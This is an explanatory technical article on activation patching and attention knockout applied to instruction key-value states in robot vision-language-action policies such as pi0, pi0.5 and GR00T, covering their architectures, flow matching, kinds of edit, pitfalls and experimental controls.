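# Patching Instruction Key-Value States from a Vision-Language Backbone into a Flow-Matching Action Expert

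## How pi0 and GR00T pass an instruction to the action expert

A vision-language-action policy is a neural network that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Most current policies have two parts, a backbone and an action expert. The backbone is a pretrained vision-language model that encodes the images and the instruction. The action expert is a separate, usually smaller transformer that turns random noise into a short sequence of robot actions, attending to the backbone's internal states at each step of this process. The instruction can affect the robot's actions only through those states, because the action expert never receives the instruction as text.

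That makes the states an obvious place to intervene. A researcher can store them during a run with one instruction, write them into a run with another, and see which task the robot attempts. This method, activation patching, comes from work on language models, where researchers use it to find the components responsible for a behaviour. In a robot policy, the conclusions a swap supports depend on which states the action expert reads, at which of its layers it reads them, and how much information the states at one position already contain from other positions. Physical Intelligence's pi0 models and NVIDIA's GR00T models differ in all three respects.

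### LIBERO, and which of its tasks need the instruction

Most of the experiments use LIBERO (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm manipulates household objects. It has 130 tasks, each with 50 human-guided demonstrations. A task consists of an instruction, a starting layout and a goal that the simulator can check. The goal is one or more simple conditions that must all be true, such as "X is open" or "A is in B". The running example is one of the LIBERO instructions, "Open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it."

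The tasks fall into four suites. In LIBERO-Spatial, the arm always places a bowl on a plate, but the scene contains two identical bowls and the instruction specifies which one by its location. In LIBERO-Object, each task has a different target object. *TGRPO* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning these policies, lists the instructions, which all follow the pattern "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", with other objects such as the cream cheese, ketchup or milk in place of the soup. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their arrangement fixed and changes only what the arm should do with them. LIBERO-100 mixes these kinds of variation and contains 90 short tasks and 10 long ones, with the long set often called LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10.

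In principle, Goal is the suite that requires language, because its ten tasks share the same starting picture. In Object, the policy can often infer the task from the picture, because it saw each scene paired with one target during training. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, checked this by replacing the instruction with an empty string. The table gives success rates with and without the instruction for three policies: pi0.5, the successor of pi0; OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert; and X-VLA, a smaller flow-based model.

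| Policy | Goal | Object | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi0.5 | 90% → 6% | 92% → 22% | 88% → 62% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.8% → 12% | 99.2% → 96% | 92.4% → 58% |
| X-VLA | 98.8% → 10% | 98.8% → 60% | 95.6% → 48% |

When the instruction is deleted, scores on the Goal suite collapse for every policy, as expected. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT loses almost nothing, which shows that the images are enough to identify the task, yet pi0.5 falls to 22%. This is probably not because pi0.5 lacks information it needs. More likely, an empty string is unfamiliar to policies that always had a sentence in training, and some handle it worse than others. So a drop after deleting the instruction does not by itself show that the policy had been using the instruction's content. The Spatial scores are not far from what picking one of the two bowls at random would give.

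A policy can also score highly on LIBERO while making little use of language. Liu and colleagues found that pretrained embeddings of the task descriptions did no better than embeddings of bare task IDs. With only a few dozen known sentences, a policy can treat each as a label. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that pi0 scores 96.8% on Spatial, 98.8% on Object, 95.8% on Goal and 85.2% on the long tasks. Scores this high make it hard to tell good policies apart, but they suit patching, which needs a policy that reliably does the task without intervention.

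### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

Both parts of the policy are transformers, networks that process a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced pi0, uses the term for any slot in the sequence, whether it holds a word of the instruction, a patch of a camera image, or a single robot action. Each token has a vector of numbers that passes from layer to layer. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream.

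Attention is how tokens exchange information. A layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector, using a separate learned matrix for each. To update the token "bowl", the layer compares the query of "bowl" with the keys of all the tokens, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the values. A token's key thus governs how much weight it receives, and its value is the content passed on. A mask can block particular pairs of tokens by setting their weight to zero.

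After a few layers, the vector at "drawer" also encodes information about "top", the verb and, where the attention mask permits, the image. Image tokens can likewise encode parts of the instruction. The instruction can therefore reach the actions by a direct route, in which action tokens attend to the instruction tokens, or by an image route, in which image tokens first pick up information from the instruction inside the backbone and action tokens then attend to those image tokens.

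### Flow matching

Robot actions are continuous quantities such as joint angles, and pi0 does not spell them out as words. It generates them by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods used in image generators. One run of the action expert produces an action chunk, 50 consecutive actions in pi0. Let A be a chunk from a demonstration and ε a chunk of the same shape filled with Gaussian noise. Time τ runs from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished action, and a straight line connects the two:

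x(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The velocity along this line is its derivative with respect to τ, which is the same at every point: A − ε. Training shows the network a point on the line, the time τ and the observation o (images, instruction and the robot's joint positions), and penalises the squared error of its predicted velocity v:

L = E ‖v(x(τ), τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

The expectation runs over demonstrations, noise samples and times. To produce a movement, the policy starts from fresh noise, x(0) = ε, and takes small steps along the predicted velocity, which is Euler's method for solving a differential equation:

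x(τ + δ) = x(τ) + δ · v(x(τ), τ, o)

pi0 and pi0.5 take 10 steps of δ = 0.1. GR00T N1.5 and N1.7 take 4 steps of δ = 0.25.

The original paper by Black and colleagues prints the target with the opposite sign, as ε − A. That sign fits a time variable that runs from action to noise, but with the paper's own update rule it would move the sample away from the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026), a patching study of pi0.5 and GR00T N1.7, gives the target with the sign used here.

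Many demonstrations can pass near the same noisy point, and the squared error then pulls the prediction towards their average velocity. The observation, which includes the instruction, narrows that average. In a LIBERO-Goal scene at τ = 0, the noisy chunk contains no information about the task and the image fits ten tasks, so only the instruction can distinguish opening the drawer from the other nine. Later in the process, x(τ) already leans towards one movement. For a related reason, Black and colleagues train pi0 with times drawn from a beta distribution that favours small τ, where the chunk is noisiest. They argue that predicting the average action from an observation is much harder than predicting the average image from a caption, because the observation constrains the action much more tightly.

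The initial noise is the only random input to sampling, so if an edited run and an unedited run start from the same noise, any difference in the action chunk can be attributed to the edit. This control is less reliable over a whole episode. In paired interventions on pi0.5, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026, *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*) found that two executions of the same policy still differed in success in 7 to 11% of episodes, because attention computations on a GPU are not exactly reproducible.

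### pi0 and pi0.5: a cache at every layer

pi0 is a single transformer with two sets of weights. Images and instruction go through the backbone weights, which Physical Intelligence initialised from PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The robot's joint state and the noisy actions go through the action expert, about 300 million parameters that start from scratch. Both have 18 layers, and they meet only inside attention.

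A run begins with two or three camera images. A vision encoder turns each into a set of image tokens, which form one sequence, the prefix, together with the instruction's language tokens. In the pi0.5 network that Zheng and colleagues measured, the order is a start token, then the image tokens, then the language tokens. Action tokens attend heavily to the start token although its value vector is small, and setting that vector to zero raised success by 13.2 points in one paired run and 6.0 in another. Neither the start token nor the newline that closes the text has task content, so "instruction positions" here means only the positions of the instruction's own words.

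Within pi0's prefix, attention runs both ways. The image patches that show the cabinet can attend to the word "drawer", and "drawer" can attend to those patches. This matters for patching because the image tokens can absorb the instruction from the first backbone layer on. In most language models, a token cannot attend to later tokens. If pi0 worked that way and placed the images first, its image tokens could never absorb the instruction. The vision encoder processes the images without access to the text.

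The mask prevents prefix tokens from attending to the robot state or the actions. Black and colleagues chose this to keep the backbone's inputs close to those used in pretraining. It also means the prefix's keys and values don't depend on the noisy actions, so they stay the same through all ten denoising steps. The policy computes them once per observation, stores them for every layer, and then runs only the action tokens. On a consumer graphics card, the image encoders take 14 milliseconds, the pass over the observation takes 32, and all ten passes of the action expert take 27. Repeating the observation pass at every step would take 320 milliseconds instead of 32.

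The published dimensions give the size of this cache. PaliGemma's language model has 18 layers, one key-value head per layer and a head width of 256. For each token the cache therefore holds

18 layers × 1 head × 256 numbers × 2 (a key and a value) = 9,216 numbers,

or 18 kilobytes at two bytes per number. The running example has 13 words. At one token per word its share of the cache comes to about 120,000 numbers, and these are all that the direct route has to work with. Black and colleagues also list 18 query heads, which looks like a slip, as eight heads of width 256 already fill the model's width of 2,048. Query heads do not enter the cache in any case. But because they all share the single key-value head, a change to one stored key or value affects every head of that layer.

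Next come the action tokens, one for each of the 50 actions in the chunk. At each layer the action expert computes their queries, keys and values with its own weights. Its vectors are only 1,024 wide, half the backbone's width, but the two networks use the same head width, so the action tokens' queries can be compared with the backbone's keys directly. Write K and V for the stored keys and values of the backbone at one layer, and Q′, K′ and V′ for those of the action expert at the same layer. The attention output for the action tokens is

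softmax(Q′ [K; K′]ᵀ / √d + M) [V; V′]

where the semicolon stacks one set of tokens on top of the other, d is the head width, and M is the mask, 0 for permitted pairs and minus infinity for forbidden ones. Driess and colleagues write the result as a sum of two parts, PV + P′V′, with P the weights on backbone tokens and P′ the weights on the expert's own. The first part splits further by position. For a single action token,

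PV = Σ (instruction positions) pⱼvⱼ + Σ (image positions) pⱼvⱼ + Σ (start, newline) pⱼvⱼ

and the first two sums are the direct route and the image route at that layer. They are not independent of each other. All the weights come out of one softmax and add up to one, so masking the instruction positions does more than delete the first sum; it also enlarges the remaining weights, including those on the action tokens themselves.

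The effect a patch can have depends on its layer, because each layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream that enters it. At the first layer, the stored states at "bowl" reflect only the word and its position, and those of the image tokens contain nothing from the instruction, so the instruction can reach the action expert only by the direct route. The image route opens at the second layer and can carry more of the instruction in later layers. What the eighteenth backbone layer adds to the residual stream has no effect on the actions, because no later layer computes keys and values from it.

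Both networks use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on a token's position in the sequence. The stored keys already include this rotation, so a key copied from the sixth word of one instruction to the ninth word of another has the wrong angle for its new position. This is one reason experimenters like to pair instructions of equal token length.

pi0.5 keeps the whole arrangement. Its action expert attends to the backbone's tokens at every layer, and the serving framework SGLang implements it in just this order, one encoding of the prefix followed by the denoising loop. The differences lie around the edges. pi0 mixes the time τ into each action token at the input, while pi0.5 feeds it into every layer, where it scales the attention output. The robot's joint state has moved too: in pi0 it is a token on the action expert's side, whereas the diagram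 in OpenTau, an independent reimplementation, has it entering the backbone along with the images and the text.

Training differs more, and that affects what the cached states contain. In pi0, the flow-matching error flows back from the untrained action expert into the backbone, and Driess and colleagues show that this damages language following. In one of their examples, a robot running pi0 is told to put a spoon in the bin and grasps a piece of trash instead. Physical Intelligence first trained pi0.5 on actions written as discrete tokens, which the backbone predicts as it would predict words, and added the action expert later. The recipe that Driess and colleagues call knowledge insulation trains the backbone on action tokens and the action expert on flow matching at the same time, but blocks the flow-matching gradient at the stored keys and values. The equation above still holds during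 a run. But a backbone that has learned to predict action tokens must hold enough information to infer the movement, so its cached states may encode something closer to a plan than to a sentence. Even so, Driess and colleagues call language following "still far from perfect" and suspect that correlations in the training data are responsible.

The full pi0.5 can also generate a subtask in words before it acts. According to LeRobot's model card, *π₀.₅ (Pi05)*, the public weights include only the flow-matching part, without the subtask step. The typed instruction is therefore the only language involved in experiments on the public model.

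### GR00T: one set of output vectors

In GR00T, the backbone finishes running before the action expert starts, and the action expert works from the backbone's output. GR00T N1.5 takes one vector per token from a single backbone layer and passes these vectors through four more self-attention layers. Grant and colleagues abbreviate the design as "DiT-Eagle-VL-SA", where DiT is the diffusion transformer used as the action expert, Eagle is the vision-language model used as the backbone, and VL-SA is the self-attention over vision-language tokens between the two.

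The action expert reads the resulting vectors by cross-attention, in which the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. If Z stands for the set of output vectors, a cross-attention layer computes

softmax(Q′ (ZW)ᵀ / √d) ZU

with W and U as that layer's own learned matrices for keys and values. Such layers alternate with self-attention layers, in which the expert's own tokens attend to each other. Compared with pi0, the action tokens have dropped out of the softmax. Instruction and image tokens compete for weight only among themselves, and if a researcher masks the instruction, all of its weight goes to the rest of the observation.

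A larger difference is the depth at which the action expert reads the instruction. pi0's expert reads it at 18 successive layers, from the words with no context at the first to heavily contextual states at the last. GR00T's expert reads only a single late representation, Z, which each cross-attention layer projects separately into keys and values. Replacing the vectors in Z at the instruction positions therefore changes the input to every cross-attention layer, and an earlier backbone layer, such as layer 5, cannot be patched separately in what the expert reads. A finer edit is still possible on the projected keys and values. These do not depend on τ, and Jetson AI Lab's deployment guide, *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, describes computing them once and reusing them in all four denoising steps, much like pi0's key-value cache.

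GR00T N1.7 changes the backbone and the reading schedule. NVIDIA's model card *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* names Cosmos-Reason2-2B, a model in the Qwen3-VL family, as the replacement for N1.6's Eagle backbone. According to Jetson AI Lab, the loader discards 12 of the 28 text layers and takes the output of the sixteenth, which then passes through four self-attention layers, as in N1.5, to a 32-layer action expert. NVIDIA describes the backbone's output as "high-level action tokens", but these are hidden vectors, one per image or text token, so the instruction positions can still be identified.

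The new element is a mask on the action expert's side. Wulff and Cangelosi report that N1.7 attends to language tokens only in every n-th layer, with n = 4 by default. If all 32 layers are counted, the action tokens can attend directly to the instruction in eight of them. In the other cross-attention layers, the instruction can affect the action tokens only through image tokens that already contain information from it, or through information that the action tokens picked up in earlier layers and still carry in their residual stream.

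How much of the instruction the image tokens can absorb depends on the backbone's attention, which also differs between GR00T and pi0. The language models inside Eagle and Qwen3-VL are decoders with a causal mask, so a token attends only to tokens before it. When the prompt puts the images before the instruction, the image tokens leave the backbone with no information about the instruction. The four added self-attention layers have no causal mask, so a patch showing the cabinet can first take up "drawer" there. On this reading, GR00T does have an image route, but it can form only in those four layers, compared with seventeen in pi0. If the instruction came first, the image tokens could attend to it throughout the backbone, but the instruction's states would contain no image information until the four added layers.

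### SmolVLA and newer models

SmolVLA, a policy with only 450 million parameters, falls between the two families. Grant and colleagues describe its action expert as alternating between cross-attention to the vision-language model and self-attention over the action tokens. This alternation resembles GR00T's. An instruction edit can enter the action expert at fewer layers than in pi0, where every layer of the action expert attends to the backbone. SmolVLA's self-attention layers can only process information that the action tokens have already taken in.

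Later models have mostly kept these designs. The descriptions of pi0.6 and pi0.7 here are based on OpenTau's reimplementations. OpenTau's pi0.6 pairs a Gemma 3 backbone with an action expert of about 860 million parameters. It deliberately uses the same block-wise mask at every layer, although Gemma 3 on its own alternates between local and global attention. OpenTau's pi0.7 also has a Gemma 3 backbone and a separate action expert. Researchers have used the pi0 design with other backbones too. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) attach a pi0-style action expert to Qwen3-VL-4B and share the key-value cache between the two, with chunks of 16 actions instead of 50. They consider LIBERO nearly saturated and mainly useful for checking basic capability, and they also test on perturbed versions of its tasks.

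## Ways to edit the instruction inside the model

Suppose pi0 receives the instruction "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". The word "milk" has a fixed position in the token sequence, but after a few layers the states at other positions also contain information about it. Replacing the states at the position of "milk" may therefore not replace everything the word contributed. For this reason, we distinguish instruction positions, where the instruction's tokens are, from instruction content, which is whatever in the model's states would differ if the instruction had been different. Instruction content can be at any position.

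Because attention runs both ways within pi0's prefix, the state at "milk" may encode where the carton stands, and image states may encode the word. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the instruction ends up in the image tokens. They replaced only the name of the requested object with the name of another visible object, kept the images the same, and recorded how much each image token's keys and values changed. In pi0.5, the keys of tokens showing the two named objects changed a median of 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the keys of tokens showing neither. In pi0, the ratio was 0.4 to 0.5, so the tokens showing the named objects changed less than the rest of the image. Image tokens therefore take up the name in both models, but it concentrates on the objects it could refer to only in pi0.5.

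MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, two other open-source policies, place the images first and use a causal mask, so their image states contain nothing from the instruction. Text after the instruction can still carry information from it, so the instruction positions may not be the only ones that matter. Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* that MolmoAct2 holds task-dependent information at the text positions that follow the instruction, while pi0.5 also holds it at image positions.

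The "direct route" and "image route" are named for where the action tokens read information, at instruction positions or image positions, not for what that information is. In pi0, the direct route can carry facts about the scene because the instruction states have absorbed them. Instruction information can also reach the action tokens through other tokens. The start and newline tokens can absorb it like any other prefix token, and in pi0 the robot-state token attends to the instruction and the action tokens attend to the robot-state token.

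### Patching and knockout in language models

Both main techniques come from research on language models. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining these methods to non-experts, illustrates activation patching with three passes through a model. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" in the first pass, and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" in the second. The third pass repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower pass. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the change in that context. The method follows the reasoning of causal mediation analysis, which sets an intermediate variable to the value it would have had under a different input and observes the outcome. Swann and colleagues credit the technique to Vig and colleagues (2020) and Geiger and colleagues (2021).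 In the robot experiments, the donor run supplies the states and the recipient run receives them.

Attention knockout, which Swann and colleagues attribute to Geva and colleagues (2023), blocks attention to selected positions at chosen layers without editing the states themselves. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applied it to pi0.5 and to OpenVLA, a policy that predicts its actions as tokens. A knockout that destroys a behaviour shows that the blocked links were necessary under that intervention, while a successful patch shows that the copied states were sufficient in the recipient's context. Neither result implies the other, since a policy may have two routes that are each sufficient alone.

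*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls for evidence that patching restores the behaviour, that ablation destroys it, and that the effect holds on examples not used to find it. It also warns that redundant circuits can hide a component's role. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) summarises two earlier, often-cited guides. Zhang and Nanda showed that results can vary substantially with the metric and the way of corrupting the input. Heimersheim and Nanda treat a patching result as evidence of a causal contribution in one specified setup, not as a full account of the model's algorithm.

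Patching a language model usually changes its activations during the forward pass, so later layers spread the change to other tokens. In a policy such as pi0, an experimenter can also edit the cached key-value states after the backbone has run, so the backbone never processes the change.

### Four kinds of edit

Let o be the camera images, ℓ the recipient's instruction and ℓ* the donor's. Write T(o, ℓ) for the cached states at instruction positions and M(o, ℓ) for those at image positions. If the start and newline tokens are left aside and the initial noise is fixed, the unedited action chunk is

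F(T(o, ℓ), M(o, ℓ))

where F stands for the action expert with all its denoising steps.

**Changing the prompt** means running everything again with the donor instruction. The result is F(T(o, ℓ*), M(o, ℓ*)), so both routes carry the donor instruction. This is the natural baseline for the other edits because it shows what the policy does when it receives ℓ* in the ordinary way. Even this simple edit can go wrong. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released evaluation code of LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark of altered LIBERO tasks, read the instruction from the file name, so the policy received the old instruction while the simulator scored the new task. Experimenters can catch this kind of error by checking the string that reaches the tokenizer.

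**An upstream edit** replaces the residual stream at instruction positions inside the backbone and lets the remaining layers run. If the edit applies to the vectors entering layer k of pi0, the keys and values at instruction positions in that layer come from the donor. The image tokens attend to them there, so the image states change from layer k + 1 onwards. An early edit can therefore affect the action expert through both the instruction states and the image states. Editing the input to the first layer is equivalent to changing the prompt if the instructions have equal length. Editing the input to the last layer changes only that layer's cached instruction states, because there are no later image states for the action expert to use. For an edit in between, the action expert also attends to the cached states of layers 1 to k − 1, which still come from the recipient's instruction.

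**A cache-only edit** waits until the backbone has finished and then replaces stored states. At instruction positions it gives

F(T(o, ℓ*), M(o, ℓ))

The image states still come from the run with ℓ. If the movement changes, the new information came in by the direct route. If it doesn't, the donor's instruction may still be able to steer the arm by the image route, which this edit does not test. The complementary edit, F(T(o, ℓ), M(o, ℓ*)), replaces the image states and leaves the instruction states unchanged.

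Swann and colleagues call a cache-only edit "interface patching" and apply it to selected positions and blocks of the action expert. An experimenter can patch the word "milk" at layer 12 alone, or every instruction position at every layer. They use the corresponding edit inside the backbone to trace how the information forms before the action expert receives it.

**An attention cut** sets entries of the attention mask to minus infinity before the softmax, so that one group of tokens gives no weight to another. Stopping action tokens from attending to instruction positions removes the direct route. Stopping image tokens from attending to instruction positions removes the image route. In a two-way prefix, this second cut also somewhat changes what the direct route delivers, because the instruction tokens attend to image tokens whose states have changed.

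The direction of an attention cut matters for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues stop image tokens from attending to the instruction but let the instruction attend to the images. Shi and colleagues block attention between image and text tokens in both directions. This also prevents the "milk" token from picking up the carton's location, so it removes more than the instruction's route through the image tokens.

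| Edit | Cached states at instruction positions | Cached states at image positions | Route tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | Donor instruction | Donor instruction | Both |
| Upstream edit entering layer k | Donor at k, recomputed after k | Recomputed from k + 1 | Both if early, direct only at the last layer |
| Cache-only edit at instruction positions | Donor instruction | Unchanged | Direct |
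| Cut action tokens from instruction | Present, but action tokens cannot attend to them | Unchanged | Direct |
| Cut image tokens from instruction | Affected through the image states | Computed without the instruction | Image |

A mask is easy to get wrong, because a single forgotten link lets the information through. In pi0, for example, the direct cut has to cover the robot-state token too. Zhang and colleagues tested their masks by changing what each cut should hide. They overwrote every stored key and value at the instruction positions in 250 pi0.5 episodes with relocated objects. The action chunk never changed under the direct cut, but it changed in every episode without the cut. To test the image cut, they shuffled the instruction's words, and the image tokens' keys and values stayed identical in all layers. These checks take little effort and would catch most implementation errors.

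### One edit, many layers: GR00T

In GR00T, cross-attention layer i computes its keys and values from the shared output vectors Z:

Kᵢ = ZWᵢ and Vᵢ = ZUᵢ

Replacing the vector z at one instruction position with a donor vector z* changes that position's key by (z* − z)Wᵢ and its value by (z* − z)Uᵢ in every layer i that attends to it. In pi0, the same change would take a separate replacement at each layer. But replacing z always changes the key and value together, so an experimenter who wants to change only one of them, or only one layer, has to edit Kᵢ or Vᵢ after the projection.

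Four self-attention layers sit between the backbone and the action expert, so it matters whether an edit is made before or after them. Let Y be the vectors that enter these layers and Z the vectors that leave them. Editing Z at instruction positions is a cache-only edit and tests the direct route. Editing Y is an upstream edit, because the image tokens can still attend to the new instruction vectors in those four layers.

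When the images precede the instruction, the causal backbone produces the same image vectors in Y for every instruction. Replacing the instruction vectors in Y, along with those of any later text, therefore gives exactly the Z that the donor prompt would have produced in that scene. Replacing the same positions in Z instead puts the donor's instruction states beside image states that already contain information from the recipient's instruction. Any difference between the movements these two edits produce comes from what the image tokens take up from the instruction in the four layers.

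Chen and colleagues replace the whole feature sequence that the action expert attends to in GR00T N1.7, and the whole prefix cache in pi0.5. These are cache-only edits, but they also cover the image positions, so they cannot separate the two routes.

### Keys, values and two ways to remove a token

An invented example shows what these edits do inside one attention head. An action token attends to one image token and one instruction token, and each value is a single number. The image token has weight 0.75 and value 0.4. The instruction token has weight 0.25 and value 1. The output is

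0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.55

The weights come from a softmax over two scores, so a three-to-one ratio means the image token's score is higher by ln 3, about 1.1. Suppose the donor's instruction token has the value −1 and a key that raises its score by 1.1, which makes the two weights equal.

| Edit to the instruction token | Image weight | Instruction weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
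| Donor value | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Donor key | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Donor key and value | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Value set to zero | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Token masked | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

Keys and values can be swapped separately. Swapping in a donor value changes what the action token receives from the instruction, but not how much attention it pays to it. A donor key changes the amount of attention the instruction gets, and so also the share left for the image. In this example, the donor key alone makes the recipient's own instruction more influential and raises the output to 0.7. With the donor value already in place, the same key lowers the output to −0.3.

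The edits in the last two rows both remove the instruction token's contribution, but they give different outputs. Zeroing the value leaves the token's weight at 0.25, so the image still contributes 0.3. Masking takes the token out of the softmax, which raises the image token's weight to 1. Setting the key to zero leaves the token in place, because its score becomes zero and the softmax turns that into a positive weight, possibly a larger one than before.

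The difference can be large in a real policy. In pi0.5, Zheng and colleagues edited the start token in 15 initial states and compared the resulting action chunks with unedited ones. The median change was 0.036 when they masked the token, 0.238 when they zeroed its value, and 0.003 when they replaced the value with one from another observation. They conclude that this value acts as a nearly constant bias that the network needs. Anyone who had only zeroed it might have thought it carried information about the scene. An instruction token may behave differently, but a large effect from zeroing it can also mean that the policy depends on having something at that position.

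The example also shows why the effects of separate patches don't add up. Relative to 0.55, patching only the donor value changes the output by −0.5, and patching only the donor key changes it by +0.15. These effects sum to −0.35, but patching both together changes the output by −0.85. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) explains the general case. Patching replaces one component while the rest of the network still processes the original input, so it measures the component's own effect plus an interaction between the new state and the original states around it.

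For a policy, the surroundings of the instruction states include the image states. In the example, the donor value lowers the output by 0.5 as long as the image token keeps three quarters of the attention. If the donor's image state had a lower score and the weights were equal, the same swap would lower it by 1. An experiment on the direct route can check for this by making the swap twice, once beside the recipient's image states and once beside the donor's:

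F(T*, M) − F(T, M) and F(T*, M*) − F(T, M*)

where the star marks states computed with the donor instruction. If the two differences disagree, there is no single number for how much the direct route contributes.

### Instructions of different lengths

Copying states position by position misaligns the words when two instructions differ in length. "Pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket" is one word longer than the version with "milk", so the state of "and" from the milk instruction replaces the state of "soup", and every later word is off by one. The easiest remedy is to choose pairs with the same number of tokens, perhaps "alphabet soup" and "orange juice", using the model's tokenizer to count because a word can take several tokens. For instructions of different lengths, an experimenter can match words by role and copy only the states for the object's name.

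In a cache-only swap of the entire instruction, the experimenter can delete all the recipient's instruction entries and insert all the donor's, even if the two instructions differ in length, because attention does not require a fixed number of keys and values. An upstream edit is more constrained because the backbone is still processing a sequence of fixed length. Grant and colleagues met the same problem when they copied whole residual streams between episodes. When the lengths differed, they overwrote only the 50 action positions and left the image and prompt tokens unchanged. That edit comes after both routes have delivered their information, so it cannot show which route the instruction's effect came through.

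The layout of the prefix also needs checking, because a token index copied from one implementation could select the wrong token in another. Zheng and colleagues place the start token before the images in the pi0.5 network they measured, while Shi and colleagues describe an input with it between the images and the instruction.

### Position information in the keys

A copied key also brings along the rotary embedding of its old position. For a query q at position m and a key k at position n, the score depends on

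(R_m q)ᵀ(R_n k) = qᵀR_(n−m)k

where R_n is the rotation for position n. Only the distance between the two tokens matters, so the action tokens attend to a misplaced key as if it still stood in its old position. To move it properly, the experimenter has to rotate it by the difference between the two positions. Values carry no rotation, so a swap of values alone avoids the problem. GR00T's output vectors are not rotated keys either, although their content can still reflect where a token stood.

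Token positions can affect attention considerably. At the first layer of pi0.5's action expert, Zheng and colleagues found that the two end tokens of the action chunk received 7.2% of the attention within the chunk at high noise. When they removed the positional rotation and kept the content, the share fell to 4.0%, which is what two of 50 tokens would get under uniform attention.

Small shifts may still do little harm. The action tokens' positions start where the prefix ends, so a longer instruction shifts them even if a cut stops the action tokens from attending to it. Zhang and colleagues tested one extra token under such a cut and found that the movement part of pi0.5's chunk changed by a median of 0.007 in normalised units, and always by less than a tenth of its largest value. This is reassuring for pairs that differ by one token, but it does not cover a four-word instruction paired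 with one of thirteen words.

### Content from the donor's scene and the robot's posture

If the donor run took place in another scene, the state at "milk" may also carry the milk's location in that scene. A robot that then moves towards that location may be responding to the copied location rather than the word. Swapping the whole cache makes the problem worse because it also copies the donor's image states. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their closed-loop swap includes the target task's visual content and removes the policy's access to the live scene.

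One of their analyses suggests that the stored states depend strongly on the scene. They took 45 episodes in which pi0.5 had carried out a familiar task other than the one requested, and compared each episode's final-layer cache with caches for ten candidate instructions. When they computed all the candidate caches from the episode's own images, the nearest one matched the executed task in 34 of the 45 episodes. In a control with mixed scenes, it matched in 7, probably because differences between scenes outweighed those between instructions.

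The remedy is to compute the donor states from the recipient's current images and change only the words. Chen and colleagues also use recorded frames from a real robot arm to swap either the instruction or the vision inside the cache while holding the other fixed. Swann and colleagues instead measure the contamination. Suppose the recipient scene has an apple on the left and a banana on the right, the donor scene has them reversed, and the instruction in both runs is to pick up the apple. The arm should still go left if the copied states encode which object to pick up, but right if they encode a location.

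Text about the robot's state raises a similar difficulty. Some implementations may write the joint positions into the prompt beside the instruction. Replacing the whole text block would then import the donor robot's posture as well as its task. In a two-way prefix, the state text could also absorb the instruction, so leaving it unpatched could pass on some of the recipient's original instruction. The pi0.5 input that Shi and colleagues describe contains only images, a start token, the instruction and a newline. Where there is state text, the donor run should use the recipient's current joint positions, and the patch should cover only the instruction's words.

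### States unlike any in training

A cache-only swap always combines states that never occurred together in training, such as instruction states for "milk" and image states influenced by "alphabet soup". Each set is ordinary on its own, but the combination may disrupt the action expert. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes more generally that a state copied from one run may be incompatible with the context of another. Zeroed, averaged or rescaled states carry the further risk of not resembling the states of any instruction.

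The mismatch grows during an episode if an experimenter keeps reusing a donor cache from the first frame. pi0.5 normally computes a new cache at every replanning step, as the arm moves and the images change, so the patched policy would be acting on outdated images. *CrossVLA* (Liu, 2026) reports this problem from an attempt to speed up pi0.5 by reusing stored keys and values across time steps. The policy stalled and failed in the only trial that allowed up to 50 consecutive reuses, and in both trials that allowed five. Three trials are weak evidence, but the instruction was unchanged in all of them, so stale states alone could explain why a patched policy fails to finish the donor's task.

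### Controls

The most basic control patches a run with its own key-value states. With the same observation and noise, the patched action chunk should equal the original, and any difference points to a bug or numerical variation. Zhang and colleagues verified that their modified network, with every cut switched off, reproduced the released policy's first chunk exactly in every episode. If a patch uses a frozen donor cache, the matching control uses the recipient's own cache, frozen at the same frame.

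A looser version copies states between two episodes of the same task. When Grant and colleagues did this with pi0.5, success fell from 93.2% to 91.0% in the Goal suite and from 86.0% to 75.2% in the suite of long tasks. Replaying states from another episode therefore lowers success even when the task is the same, so a patch from a different task has to be compared with that reduced score.

To test whether any change of the same size would have the same effect, the experimenter measures the difference between the donor's state and the recipient's, then adds a random vector of that length instead of the difference itself. Zheng and colleagues control size by rescaling the value vector they copy from another observation to the length of the one it replaces, so only the direction changes.

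A larger change in the executed actions does not always mean a larger drop in success. In one comparison, replacing the values of the chunk's two end tokens changed the actions by 0.016 to 0.017, depending on the donor, and lowered success by 3.2 to 7.2 points. Replacing two tokens near the start of the chunk changed the actions by only 0.006 but lowered success by 28.4 points. A random control should therefore use the same positions and layers as the real patch.

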